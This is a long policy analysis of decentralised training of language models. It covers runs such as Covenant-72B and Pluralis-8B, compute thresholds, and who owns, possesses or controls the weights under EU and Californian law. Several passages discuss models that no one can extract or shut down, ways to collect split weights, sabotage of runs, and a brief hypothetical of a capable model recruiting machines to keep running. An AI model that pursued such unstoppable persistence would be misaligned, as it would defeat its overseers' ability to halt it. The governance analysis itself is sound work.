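Consilience is a 40-billion-parameter model that the start-up Nous Research has been training on its network, Psyche, with contributors it approves. Lidin and colleagues tested a version from the first run, after 1.2 trillion tokens, and it scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, no better than guessing. This result is a poor guide to what Psyche can do, because the model was unfinished and the testers were promoting a competing one. Nous seems to regard the early work as a demonstration. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, the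 company announced a move "from provability to performance", starting with small experiments to choose the recipe for its next model.

Covenant-72B is a more impressive result. Covenant AI, the company behind a network called Templar, trained this 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens and published a report on it in March 2026. On the same version of MMLU that Lidin and colleagues gave Consilience, it scored 67.1 per cent, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B and 32.7 for INTELLECT-1. It did worse than the Llama model on some other tests, such as the common-sense test HellaSwag, where it scored 80.6 against 84.3. Overall, it roughly matched a model that Meta had released almost three years earlier, in 2023.

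The membership figures show that a coordinator may know little about who has the weights. At least 70 different participants contributed. The exact number is unknown because Lidin and colleagues counted account numbers on a blockchain (a shared public ledger), and an account can change hands. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the software used updates from 16.9 of them. The other seven or so also needed a current copy of the model to do their work, so a list of participants whose updates were used would omit some who had the model.

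Membership was open, but Covenant AI expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. The company also directed the run. It chose the data, changed the learning schedule when participation fell, did the final fine-tuning itself and released the weights, including intermediate checkpoints. The run used Bittensor, a blockchain network on which each project has an owner, who receives 18 per cent of the newly created cryptocurrency tokens, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026).

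### Splitting a model by layers

A language model consists of layers, and each layer transforms the previous layer's output. A project can therefore split the model into consecutive groups of layers and give each group to different machines. No machine has to fit the whole model in its memory, so people with ordinary graphics cards can take part.

Pluralis-8B, which ran from 14 May to 23 June 2026, had seven such groups. A program called a trainer sends a piece of text to a machine with the first group of layers, and that machine returns its intermediate results. The trainer passes these to a machine with the second group, and so on until the last group produces a prediction and measures the error. Corrections then travel back along the same path, and each machine adjusts only its own layers. The trainer handles everything that passes between the groups but holds no weights.

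Avraham and colleagues calculate that a passage of 4,096 tokens produces 671 megabits of intermediate results at each boundary, which would take more than three seconds to send over a 200-megabit connection. They designed the model so that about 51 numbers per token could replace the usual 5,120. Several machines held copies of each group, and every 20 steps they averaged 5 per cent of their weights to keep the copies close together.

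The model has 8.6 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens. The 330 contributing machines were mostly consumer graphics cards, and machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during training. Per unit of computing power, the network processed text at 63 per cent of the rate of a conventional H100 cluster. The training error stayed close to that of a comparable run on a single cluster. In September, Pluralis followed it with a 13-billion-parameter model, but trained it on only 62.4 billion tokens. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes that run as a systems test.

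Avraham and colleagues write that in their system "no single party ever possesses the full weights", but their description of Pluralis-8B supports this only for the contributors. Contributors could join only the five middle groups, so even all their machines together would have lacked the first and last groups. Pluralis kept 8 machines on the first group, 16 on the last and 4 on each of the others, and its machines regularly saved checkpoints, so the company could have put together the full model at any time. They acknowledge elsewhere in the report that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

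Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power, at least at first. On 19 May, Pluralis's own public dashboard showed 92 per cent of the network's capacity coming from the company and 8 per cent from contributors. Pluralis had run the first 5,000 steps alone. At the speed shown on the dashboard, those steps would have taken about four days, so the run had probably been open to contributors for only a day or so.

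A contributor could also try to collect the model one group at a time by leaving and rejoining under new names. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2026), also from Pluralis, proposes a defence that makes pieces from different times incompatible. At regular intervals, one group applies a random transformation to its weights and a neighbouring group applies the inverse, so the two cancel out and the model behaves as before.

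In a toy model with two weights, the first group multiplies its input by 2 and the second multiplies the result by 5, so the whole model multiplies by 10. The first transformation multiplies the first weight by 4 and divides the second by 4, which changes them to 8 and 5/4. The next does the same with 3, and the weights become 24 and 5/12. The model still multiplies by 10 after each transformation. But someone who copied the first weight when it was 8 and the second when it was 5/12 has a model that multiplies by 3⅓. In a real model, the transformations are large matrices of random numbers, which the machines delete after use.

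Long and colleagues tested the method on existing models with roughly half a billion and one billion parameters. Ten thousand transformations left output quality practically unchanged, and the extra work lengthened training by 1.6 per cent. They also attacked their own scheme by retraining mismatched pieces until they fitted, which took at least 60 per cent of the tokens needed to train from scratch. That is a strong deterrent, but it falls short of the company's original goal. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) defined a "Protocol Model" as one that no group could extract with less computing power than it would take to train a new one.

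The defence works only if no attacker has machines in every group at the same moment, because pieces from the same moment still fit together. Pluralis was in that position in its own run. For a model to be one that nobody could copy, several independent parties would have to run the first and last groups and store the checkpoints. None of the runs described here worked that way.

A Protocol Model would not be open-weight, although its code and data can be public. The weights must stay inaccessible because the plan is to sell the use of the model and share the income among the people who trained it. If the design worked perfectly, nobody could release the weights because nobody would have them. The EU Code's security commitment, which a release would end, might then continue for as long as the network did.

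### How much computing power the runs used

A common estimate of the number of operations needed to train a model is 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, producing a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out the corrections takes about four more. For INTELLECT-1 this gives 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 operations. The table compares each run with the thresholds of 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in California.

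| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated operations | Increase needed to reach 10^25 | Increase needed to reach 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 (largest) | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Already above | 2.7 times |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 | 26 times | 260 times |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 | 170 times | 1,700 times |
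| Consilience (version tested) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 35 times | 350 times |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 21 times | 210 times |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 390 times | 3,900 times |
| Pluralis-13B | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10^21 | 2,100 times | 21,000 times |

These estimates are rough. Pluralis measured 3.1 × 10^22 operations for its 8B run, about a fifth more than the formula gives, probably because the formula omits some of the computation. Epoch estimated that the largest decentralised runs up to December 2025 used as many as 6 × 10^23 operations, slightly more than the estimate for Covenant-72B here. Neither difference brings a shared run close to a threshold.

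The formula does not suit INTELLECT-2, because its contributors mostly generated text. Generating a token with a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 64 billion operations, so the run would have had to generate more than 150 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations. That is ten times as much text as Meta used to train Llama 3.

Training BLOOM in 2022 took nearly as much computation as training Covenant-72B did four years later. A consortium with time on a large public supercomputer therefore does not need the techniques for training over slow connections, and its weights stay in one place. Governments keep building larger supercomputers, so this may be an easier way for a non-commercial project to reach 10^25 operations than recruiting strangers over the internet.

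### How far decentralised training could grow

Epoch estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for the largest runs overall. The decentralised runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than the biggest company runs. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch doubts that it can keep growing that fast for that long.

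Epoch sees the supply of computers as the main limit, since the methods for training over slow connections still have plenty of room for improvement. It used two precedents to estimate how many computers people might pool. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak, which would amount to about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. The Bitcoin network represents about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of about 3 × 10^27 operations. Epoch concluded that decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, and that with longer runs they could train models on 50 to 5,000 times as much computing power as in 2025.

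Even the lower precedent exceeds the EU's threshold, though it is only a fifth of California's. The comparison is generous because Folding@home's volunteers worked on small separate tasks, whereas machines training a model together must keep exchanging results, and because Bitcoin's participants were earning money.

Epoch also expects the rapid growth to last three to six years, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. At 20-fold a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years. Three to six years would fit growth closer to fivefold a year, and growth since INTELLECT-1 looks closer to that. From the end of that run to the report on Covenant-72B, the computing power of the leading run in the table rose eightfold in 16 months, a little under fivefold a year. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but if it continued, a decentralised run would reach 10^25 in early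 2028 and 10^26 in 2029. At 20-fold a year, it would reach 10^25 in spring 2027 and 10^26 at the end of that year.

Covenant's network would have to grow a great deal before a training run of 10^25 operations was practical. Epoch estimated its effective speed at 9 × 10^17 operations a second, which would reach that total in about four months. But Lidin and colleagues' figures for batch size, participation and timing imply about 157,000 tokens a second, or 7 × 10^16 operations a second. At that speed, the run would take more than four and a half years. Epoch's estimate may be closer to the hardware's theoretical speed.

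### How common diffuse possession is before release

A model's weights are rarely spread among many parties before release, and so far only models that are small by current standards have been trained that way. Epoch looked at more than 100 papers on decentralised training for its estimate, but the large runs come from a handful of start-ups, and even they do not always use the method. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, a bigger project than its predecessor, on a conventional cluster. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead, partly because they can adopt any technique that proves useful. As electricity becomes scarce, companies may train more models across several of their own sites, with one company still holding the weights, though Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* predicts that they will first build much larger single sites.

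Only the company arrangement currently meets the computing threshold that triggers the EU's security duties for the most capable models. Training Llama 3's largest version took more than the threshold of 10^25 operations, while every shared run in the table used at most a twentieth of that amount. The shared runs are also far below SB 53's computing threshold, and its $500 million revenue threshold seems just as far off. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that six of the most prominent start-ups in the field had raised a combined $145 million or so.

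These cases also give little support to the Center for Data Innovation's worry that nobody can be identified. Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Covenant AI and Pluralis are all named organisations that set up their runs and controlled the software or who could join. A regulator could have written to any of them. In the full-copy runs, however, the coordinator could not have secured the weights on its own, because dozens of other parties also had them.

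Covenant-72B, which sent the full model to every contributor, used about 18 times as much computing power as Pluralis-8B, which split the weights among them. If a shared run crosses 10^25 floating-point operations in the next few years, it will therefore more likely be of the first kind. The first coordinator to face the EU's duties would then have to protect a model it had already sent to every contributor.

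## Ownership, possession and control of a model

A coordinator that has sent its model to every contributor still directs the training run, but dozens of other parties have the weights, and possibly nobody owns them in law. The Bureau's 2024 proposal asked about "ownership and possession" in a single phrase, and the Center for Data Innovation objected to both words together. Neither word covers control. For a security rule, it helps to keep three relations apart:

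- *Ownership* is a legal claim to the weights that other people have to respect.
- *Possession* is holding a usable copy of them.
- *Control* is the power to change the training run, admit participants, stop the run or release the result.

A company that trains a model on its own machines usually owns, possesses and controls it. In a shared training run, the model's legal owner may be unable to secure any of the servers, and a participant with no ownership may be able to leak the model.

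### Legal claims to a set of weights

Owning a disk that stores a model's weights gives no right over copies of those weights on other disks. A claim to the weights themselves has to come from intellectual property law or an agreement.

Copyright is the obvious basis for owning a model because it protects software. In the United States it covers original works by human authors, and effort or expense alone is not enough to qualify. Programmers who write training code, or their employers, normally own the copyright in that code. The weights are a harder case because software calculates them, and no person chooses or could predict any particular number. A developer could argue that people chose the data, model design and training settings, which shaped the result. Whether those choices are enough for copyright appears to be unsettled. European law separately protects databases that took a substantial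 investment, but a database must consist of items that people can look up individually, which hardly describes a model's weights.

If copyright does cover weights, the weights from a shared training run could have many owners. American law treats people who intend to merge their contributions into one work as joint authors. Each may normally use the work and license it non-exclusively without asking the others, provided they share the profits. One joint author might then be able to publish the model lawfully even if the others object. A contributor who supplies only computing power probably would not be a joint author, just as lending a printing press does not make someone an author.

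Trade secret law fits unpublished weights better. It protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, if the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, and it does not require a human author. A company that guards its weights can meet both conditions. The organizers of a training run that sends the full model to anyone with suitable hardware would struggle to show reasonable steps unless everyone had first agreed to confidentiality. Publication ends the protection. When weights are split so that no participant has the full set, the secret may be well kept even though no participant knows it, and a court would have to decide who is entitled to sue.

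Contributors can also settle the matter by contract. The terms for joining a run might assign any rights in the weights to the coordinator, or forbid contributors from keeping checkpoints after they leave. But a contract binds only those who accept it, so it would not by itself apply to a stranger who got the weights from a contributor. Suing the contributor is also difficult if the coordinator knows them only by a blockchain account number.

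The legal force of an open licence depends on what rights exist in the weights. If copyright protects them, the licensor still owns the copyright after publication and can enforce the licence's conditions, such as giving credit or, in BLOOM's case, avoiding certain uses. The licensor can also offer the same weights to somebody else on different terms or choose another licence for the next version. It usually cannot withdraw permission from people who keep to the conditions, and it has no practical way to recall their copies. If copyright does not protect the weights, the licence is at most a contract with those who accepted it, and someone who gets the file elsewhere may be free to ignore it.

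### Usable copies and powers over a run

Having part of a model, or an early version, can bring someone close to having the finished one. Long and colleagues have a way of putting a number on this. They designed it to judge whether a network could make money by selling access to its model, and it compares two amounts of computing power:

*E* = *C*(M′) / *C*(M).

*C*(M) is the computing power used to train the model. *C*(M′) is the computing power a person would need to produce an equally good one, including any they used to take part in the original training. An outsider who starts from scratch has an *E* of about 1. Someone who downloads the complete finished weights needs almost no further computing power, so their *E* is close to 0. A newcomer who joins halfway through, copies the current checkpoint and leaves has an *E* of about 0.5. That understates what the newcomer has, because the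 checkpoint is already a working model, though not as good as the finished one.

Control can also be divided, since one party may admit participants while another can switch off the machines. The power to release a model also differs from the power to keep it private. When everyone has a full copy, any one of them can release the model, so keeping it private requires all of them to cooperate. Suppose 70 people have copies, about as many as contributed to Covenant-72B, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking theirs. The chance that nobody does is 0.98^70, or about 24 per cent. If ten people instead hold a tenth of the weights each and there are no spare copies, releasing the model requires all ten, and any one of them can prevent it by refusing.

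### Five hard cases

| Case | Owner | Possessor | Controller | What is disputed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A contributor has a full intermediate checkpoint | Whoever the joining terms name, if the weights are ownable | The contributor, and everyone else with a copy | The coordinator directs the run, but the contributor can publish the checkpoint | Whether supplying computing power earns a share of ownership |
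| Ten participants have a tenth of the weights each | Whoever their agreement names, if anyone | None alone, but all ten together | All ten for release, and any one of them can block it | Whether a group can possess what no member can use |
| A cloud host stores encrypted weights without the key | The customer, if anyone | The customer | The customer, though the host can delete the file | Whether holding an unreadable file is possession |
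| A coordinator has the release key and no copy | Whoever the joining terms name, if anyone | Depends on who can obtain the encrypted file | The coordinator, at least over official releases | Whether ready access to a copy is possession |
| A person downloads a published model | The licensor keeps any rights it had | The person | The person, over that copy only | Whether the licence binds them |

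A contributor who has a checkpoint can run, alter and publish it without anyone's help. The coordinator can expel the contributor from the training run but cannot delete the file from the contributor's disk. Under copyright law, a contributor who supplied only processors would probably own no share of the model, although a project can promise them one by contract.

None of the ten participants has a working model, but if they know each other and can put the parts together in an afternoon, they are better described as possessing it jointly than as not possessing it at all. That description is less convincing if they are strangers who cannot contact one another. Nine of the ten would also be close to having the model, since they could train a replacement for the missing part, probably at much lower cost than starting again.

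The cloud host cannot use the encrypted weights, so it does not possess them in the sense that matters for theft. A regulator might still want to know about the host, because it can destroy the file, and someone who steals the file can wait for the key to leak. If the customer trains the model on the host's machines, however, ordinary processors need the weights unencrypted, and staff who can read the machines' memory could take a copy.

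Whether the coordinator possesses or controls the model depends on what its key does. If the key decrypts a file that anyone can download, the coordinator can have a usable copy within minutes, and the law often treats such ready access as possession. If only the contributors have the encrypted file, they can refuse to hand it over, and neither side has a usable model without the other. If the key only signs the official version, anyone with the weights could still leak them but could not pass the leaked file off as an official release.

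A person who downloads a published model can change or delete their own copy but has no control over the official version. The developer has no control over the downloaded copy, even if the licence gives the developer grounds to sue.

### Models that no participant can extract or stop

Alexander Long of Pluralis has proposed a kind of model that people would own without possessing. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, he argued in 2024 that volunteers could not match the largest companies' computing power, but that paid participants might exceed it. He used Bitcoin as a precedent, as Epoch AI did a year later. He estimated that Bitcoin mining drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, compared with 0.24 gigawatts for the 350,000 H100 chips that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024, though mining machines cannot train models.

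Long's scheme rewards contributors with partial ownership of the model. They receive transferable credentials in proportion to the computing power they supply, and anyone who wants to use the model needs one. The model has to be impossible to extract, because someone with a full copy could run it more cheaply in an ordinary data centre, and the credentials would lose their value. This kind of ownership depends more on engineering that keeps people out than on copyright or a contract, and Long left the technical details to later work. Pluralis still describes its aim as models "owned by the collective".

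Long and colleagues' later method stops people from combining pieces that they copied at different times, but it assumes that an attacker cannot get all the pieces at once. That assumption is weak for a model split into only a few pieces. If there are seven pieces and the network assigns machines to them at random, someone who enters 20 machines under different names has roughly a 70 per cent chance of holding all seven at once. Long and colleagues mention that a network could restrict each participant to a single piece, but somebody would then have to check identities to establish that the 20 machines belong to one person. They tested the method only in simulations on one machine.

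Long regarded the "No-Off" problem as the most serious long-term risk of his own proposal. A few people at a company can order the power cut to its servers, but a split model keeps working as long as the remaining machines have at least one copy of every piece. Long concluded that stopping it would require all participants to withdraw within a short time. They would lose income, and newcomers would have to turn down the same income. He also considered that a model capable enough to influence people could keep recruiting machines.

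His condition that everyone must withdraw is stricter than the design implies. Imagine seven pieces with 20 machines holding each. If all 20 machines with the same piece disappear at once and nobody has a backup, the model stops, even though the other 120 are still running. Departures that nobody coordinates achieve much less. If each machine leaves with probability *d*, independently of the others, the chance that every piece survives is

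(1 − *d*^20)^7.

The model survives more than 99.999 per cent of the time when *d* is 0.5, and still survives about 40 per cent of the time when *d* is 0.9. An authority would therefore do better to find everyone who has one particular piece than to persuade most of the network to leave. Long and colleagues' design makes this harder because it does not reveal which piece a machine has been given.

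Long's own emergency measure for stopping a dangerous training run is sabotage, in which someone joins repeatedly and submits bad updates. This could work if the network checks only some updates and confiscates a deposit from participants it catches cheating, since an attacker with enough money can accept those losses. If checking became easy and nearly perfect, Long thought that physical action, such as disrupting communications, might be the only option left. Better protection against saboteurs would therefore make the run harder for an authority to stop. Sabotage would also have no effect on a finished model that no longer accepts updates.

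Long nevertheless argued that Protocol Learning would reduce risk overall, because the training method and data would be public, many people would have to agree to changes, and nobody could take a private copy and remove its safeguards. The argument about private copies is sound if the weights cannot be extracted. The argument from openness is weaker, because Long claimed that a public design would remove the whole risk of poisoned models but warned in the same paper that participants might alter a model's behaviour by sending false updates. In 2026, Long and colleagues acknowledged that their method prevents anyone from inspecting or disabling the weights, which rules out some safety tests and could protect people who run harmful services. They suggested that a varied group of participants monitor the model's behaviour and enforce rules on its use. This would restore some control only if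 the group could cut off a user or halt the model.

Others have discussed the problem without solving it. Kryś and colleagues note that after a developer publishes weights, authorities can still act on the big data centres that house most of the specialised computers needed to run a large model at scale. They worry that a true peer-to-peer network could remove this option as well. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats the concern that a regulator would have no single point of control to target. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers what governments could do about training spread over small, unmonitored clusters. They could cap the memory of such clusters, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic or have intelligence agencies search for the operators. None of these measures requires an owner, but they are intrusive, and skilled operators might disguise their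 traffic.

So far the problem is hypothetical. Pluralis could have ended the Pluralis-8B run by switching off its own machines, because only they held the model's first and last pieces.

### California's control test

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have made it unlawful to start a very large training run that nobody could stop. The legislature passed it in August, but the governor vetoed it in September (CalMatters, *SB 1047*, 2024). The bill is still useful because it made what a developer had to secure depend on what the developer controlled.

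The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, along with some expensive fine-tuned versions. It required the developer to put in place reasonable protections against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification before training began. These protections had to cover "the covered model and all covered model derivatives controlled by the developer". Derivatives included unmodified copies and certain altered versions.

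It is unclear whether "controlled by the developer" applies to both the model and its derivatives or only to the derivatives. The bill's definition of a full shutdown suggests the second reading, because there the drafters attached "controlled by a developer" separately to the model and to its derivatives. On this reading, a developer had to protect the original model even without controlling it, and control only determined which copies and variants the developer also had to protect.

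The test worked best after a model's release. An unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that a developer would not control copies of a published model held by other people, so it would not need to be able to shut them down. The final text supports this reading, which answers open-source developers' objection that they cannot shut down a copy on a stranger's computer.

The bill was stricter about training. Before starting, the developer had to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, which included stopping "the training of a covered model", with no mention of control. A coordinator would therefore have broken the law by starting a run that nobody could stop. It is sensible to impose the duty before training, because the people who design a shared run can still build in a way to stop it.

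The bill did not define "controlled", which matters most for runs in which every contributor has a full copy of the model. The coordinator can change the software and refuse a contributor further updates, but it cannot delete the weights from their machine. If contributors' copies were outside its control, the coordinator could have reduced what it had to protect by handing out more of them. A court might have rejected that result, since giving the weights to unvetted strangers is hard to reconcile with preventing misuse. But the copies in such a run are identical, so it would have been difficult to tell the original model from its derivatives.

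Another provision addressed possession directly by requiring the developer's written safety protocol to make compliance a condition for anyone who wanted to "train, operate, possess, and provide external access to" its models. A coordinator would presumably have had to get contributors to agree to the protocol before sending them any weights. This would have protected confidentiality better than arguing over who controlled each copy. But it would have ended anonymous participation in practice, because a coordinator cannot easily enforce an agreement against someone it cannot identify.

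The bill also gave some people who did not control a model the power to shut it down. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator of the cluster had to be able to shut down any machines running models "under the customer's control". But the bill, like the Bureau's proposal, counted machines as a cluster only if they were connected by data-centre networking, so a training run on volunteers' home computers would have had no cluster operator to shut it down.

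### Software that nobody could own

A decision about financial software gives some idea of how a court might treat a model that no one can control anymore. The case did not involve AI, so it is only an analogy.

Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that pool users' cryptocurrency and let them withdraw it to new accounts, which makes the payments hard to trace. Its developers could at first change the central programs, but in 2020 a procedure involving more than 1,100 people made at least 20 of these programs permanently unchangeable. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. The sanctions law lets the president block "property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Six users sued. According to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, the trial court sided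 with the Treasury and found that the unchangeable programs were property.

The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision in November 2024. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Willett (2024) reasoned that property must be capable of being owned, and that ownership requires some power over a thing, typically including the power to exclude others. Nobody could change or remove the programs or keep anyone from using them. Even under the sanctions, the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money.

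The Treasury also argued that the programs were contracts, and the trial court had compared them to a vending machine. Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner who can restock or unplug it. He treated programs that somebody could still alter or disconnect as a different case. The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash as an organisation was an "entity" the government could sanction.

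Published weights resemble the unchangeable programs in that the developer cannot stop people from using them. But each person has a separate copy of the weights that they can alter or delete, whereas Tornado Cash's users all relied on the same programs. Willett also accepted that copyrights and patents can be owned, although they are intangible. If copyright covers a model's weights, someone owns that copyright even if the developer cannot recall any copies.

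The analogy fails for a model that is still in training. Its weights change constantly, and somebody can usually alter the software, turn away participants or stop the machines. It is much more like the Tornado Cash programs before 2020, when the developers still controlled them. A finished Protocol Model would also differ from the unchangeable programs. The network would exclude anyone without a credential, and participants could agree to change the model, so it would tend to count as ownable under Willett's reasoning. The analogy would be closest if a network permanently froze a model and let everyone use it.

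The decision also depended on the meaning of the word "property" in a sanctions law. A security rule can impose duties on people for what they do, such as running a training project, without deciding whether anybody owns the result. The court noted that American prosecutors had charged two of Tornado Cash's developers, even though the developers had given up control of the programs.

### Whether open-source models lack an owner or possessor

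The Center for Data Innovation treated unclear ownership as a feature of open-source projects. If weights turn out to have no copyright, however, the problem extends to models that a single company trained alone. Publishing the weights would give up any trade secret in them, so the weights of Llama 3 might have no owner, even though Meta trained them. A collaborative project with clear joining terms could have a better claim to its unpublished weights than Meta has to its published ones.

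The Center's objection about possession is strongest for full-copy runs before release, such as Covenant-72B. Even there, the difficulty is that the model has many possessors, some of them unknown, rather than none.

Someone can control a model even if nobody owns it or many people possess it. Every large shared training run so far has had a named coordinator, which set the conditions for receiving the weights.

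If a project loses its controller, the most likely cause is that the coordinator shut down during a full-copy run. Every contributor would still have a recent checkpoint, and any of them could publish it or train it further alone. To continue together, they would have to agree on which checkpoint to use, whose software to run and whom to admit, and whoever made those decisions would become the new coordinator.

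## Who the law treats as the developer or provider

The EU AI Act imposes security duties on a model's "provider", and California, New York and Illinois impose them on its "developer". Both terms refer to a person or group that has done something, such as starting a training run or publishing the resulting model. A contributor doesn't take on these duties merely by keeping a checkpoint, and a project can't avoid them by showing that nobody owns the model. A project may still be outside the duties because it is too small or earns too little, and in some projects it is hard to tell which participant took the action that makes someone a provider or developer.

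### The EU's definition of a provider

Under Article 3(3) of the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is a person, company, public authority, agency "or other body" that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. This applies whether or not the provider charges for the model, so a nonprofit or public university can be a provider. An organisation outside the EU can also be one if it places the model on the EU market.

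Volunteers might fall outside the definition of placing on the market, which means the first supply of a model, paid or free, for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity". The Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to product law, treats occasional supplies by hobbyists as non-commercial in principle. A small group could rely on this for a small model. The argument would be weak for a training run of 10^25 operations, which occupies thousands of data-centre chips for months, and weaker still if contributors earned cryptocurrency.

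The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the definition to four situations. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they are not binding because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

- An organisation that develops a model and places it on the market is the provider.
- If it pays a contractor to develop the model and then places it on the market itself, it is still the provider.
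- If it uploads the model to a repository that somebody else hosts, it also remains the provider.
- If a collaborative or consortium has various people or organisations develop a model for it and places the model on the market, the coordinator is usually the provider. The collaborative or consortium itself might be the provider instead, depending on the case.

Hugging Face therefore does not become the provider of a model that somebody else uploads to its platform. But it might well be the provider of BLOOM, because it coordinated BigScience, the temporary workshop that released the model in 2022. BLOOM took about 3.9 × 10^23 operations to train, which is above the 10^23 that the guidelines use as a rough test for a general-purpose model. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act, so whoever counts as BLOOM's provider may have to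 write a copyright policy for it by then.

The guidelines do not explain how to choose between a coordinator and a consortium. The wording of Article 3(3) suggests looking at whose name is on the model and who decided to publish it. On that reading, BLOOM's provider could be BigScience, whose name it carries, or the workshop's organisers, who decided to publish it. The choice affects whether anyone can pay a fine, because a company acting as coordinator has a bank account and staff, while a collaborative may have neither. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a body with no turnover could still be fined up to €15 million.

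Defining the provider by the act of marketing also creates a problem for security, because the weights most need guarding before they reach the market. The guidelines address this by treating a model's lifecycle as beginning with its main training run. The developer should estimate the total computing power beforehand and, if it will exceed 10^25 operations, notify the European Commission within two weeks. In effect, the Commission already considers someone a provider if they train a large model with a view to marketing it. This is simple for a company with a planned product, but a group that has not decided whether to publish its model, or who would publish it, may not yet be able to name the provider.

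### Why the open-source exemption stops at systemic risk

The AI Act's exception for open-source models has little to do with security. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) excuse the provider from three duties: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, preparing documentation for companies that build on the model, and, if the provider is outside the EU, appointing a representative inside it. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

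The cybersecurity duty is in Article 55, which applies only to models with systemic risk, and the open-source exemption does not cover those models. Most open-source projects have no cybersecurity duty under this part of the Act, whatever their licence, because their models are too small to count as having systemic risk.

The European Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models help research and innovation, and that publishing the weights, the architecture and information about use already makes a model fairly transparent. Transparency justifies less paperwork, because people can examine the model themselves, but it does not justify less security, because a plan to publish a model does not prevent tampering before release. The exemption therefore partly addresses the Center for Data Innovation's worry about administrative work, but only for models that were never subject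 to the security duty.

To qualify, a model also needs an open licence. A licence that limits use to research does not count, nor does one that requires companies with many users to obtain a separate licence. The guidelines allow proportionate safety restrictions on dangerous uses, so BLOOM's licence might qualify even though it is not strictly open-source. A Protocol Model like those Pluralis proposes would fail on two grounds, because users would have to pay for access and the weights would never be public.

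A project outside the EU whose model has systemic risk must appoint an EU representative before releasing the model there, even under an open licence. This is difficult in practice for an informal international group, because someone must agree to represent it and someone must have the authority to appoint them. The appointment would also give the regulator a person to contact.

### When further training makes somebody a provider

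Many open projects take a published model and train it further. According to the guidelines, the people who do this become providers of the modified model only if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator of such a change, the Commission uses computing power. If the original model took *C* operations to train and the modification takes *m*, the modifier is a provider when

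*m* > *C*/3.

A modifier who cannot find out or estimate *C* instead uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it does not.

Suppose a community wants to improve the largest Llama 3 model, which took about 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train. The community would become a provider if its own training crossed a limit of 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If it trained all 405 billion parameters, it would reach that limit after about 5 trillion tokens, a third of the number Meta used. Reaching it would take 25 times as much computation as the whole Covenant-72B run. A community with Covenant's resources would add little more than 1 per cent to the original total, so it would not become a provider. A community that did cross the limit would have to notify the Commission and take on all the duties for models with systemic risk, including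 cybersecurity.

If the community starts from Covenant-72B instead, the limit is only about 1.6 × 10^23 operations, or 370 billion tokens, so training on 400 billion more tokens would make the community a provider. The total training compute would still be far below 10^25 operations, so the community would have no cybersecurity duty. Under an open licence, it would mainly need a copyright policy and a data summary, both limited to the data it added.

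The fixed limits are usually stricter than limits based on *C*. If Meta had revealed too little for anyone to estimate *C*, the limit for Llama 3 would have been 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the actual limit. Modifiers therefore have a reason to find out how much computing power went into the original model.

The test leaves a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a foundation publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and a community adds 2 × 10^24. The guidelines count the computing power used to train the starting weights, so the new model's total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the Act presumes that it has systemic risk. But the community added only 22 per cent of the original computing power, less than the one-third indicator, so by that measure it is not a provider. The foundation did not do the extra training, and no one did it on the foundation's behalf,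 so a mechanical reading of the guidelines leaves no one responsible for the new model's security.

The same thing can happen gradually. If six groups in turn each add 20 per cent to the training compute of the version they received, the total almost triples, although no group adds more than a third. The European Commission could respond that the one-third figure is only an indicator and that crossing 10^25 is itself a significant change in systemic risk. That is probably the better reading, but a volunteer group could not be sure of it in advance. The Commission wrote that few modifications met the criterion in 2025 and that the test was mainly meant for the future.

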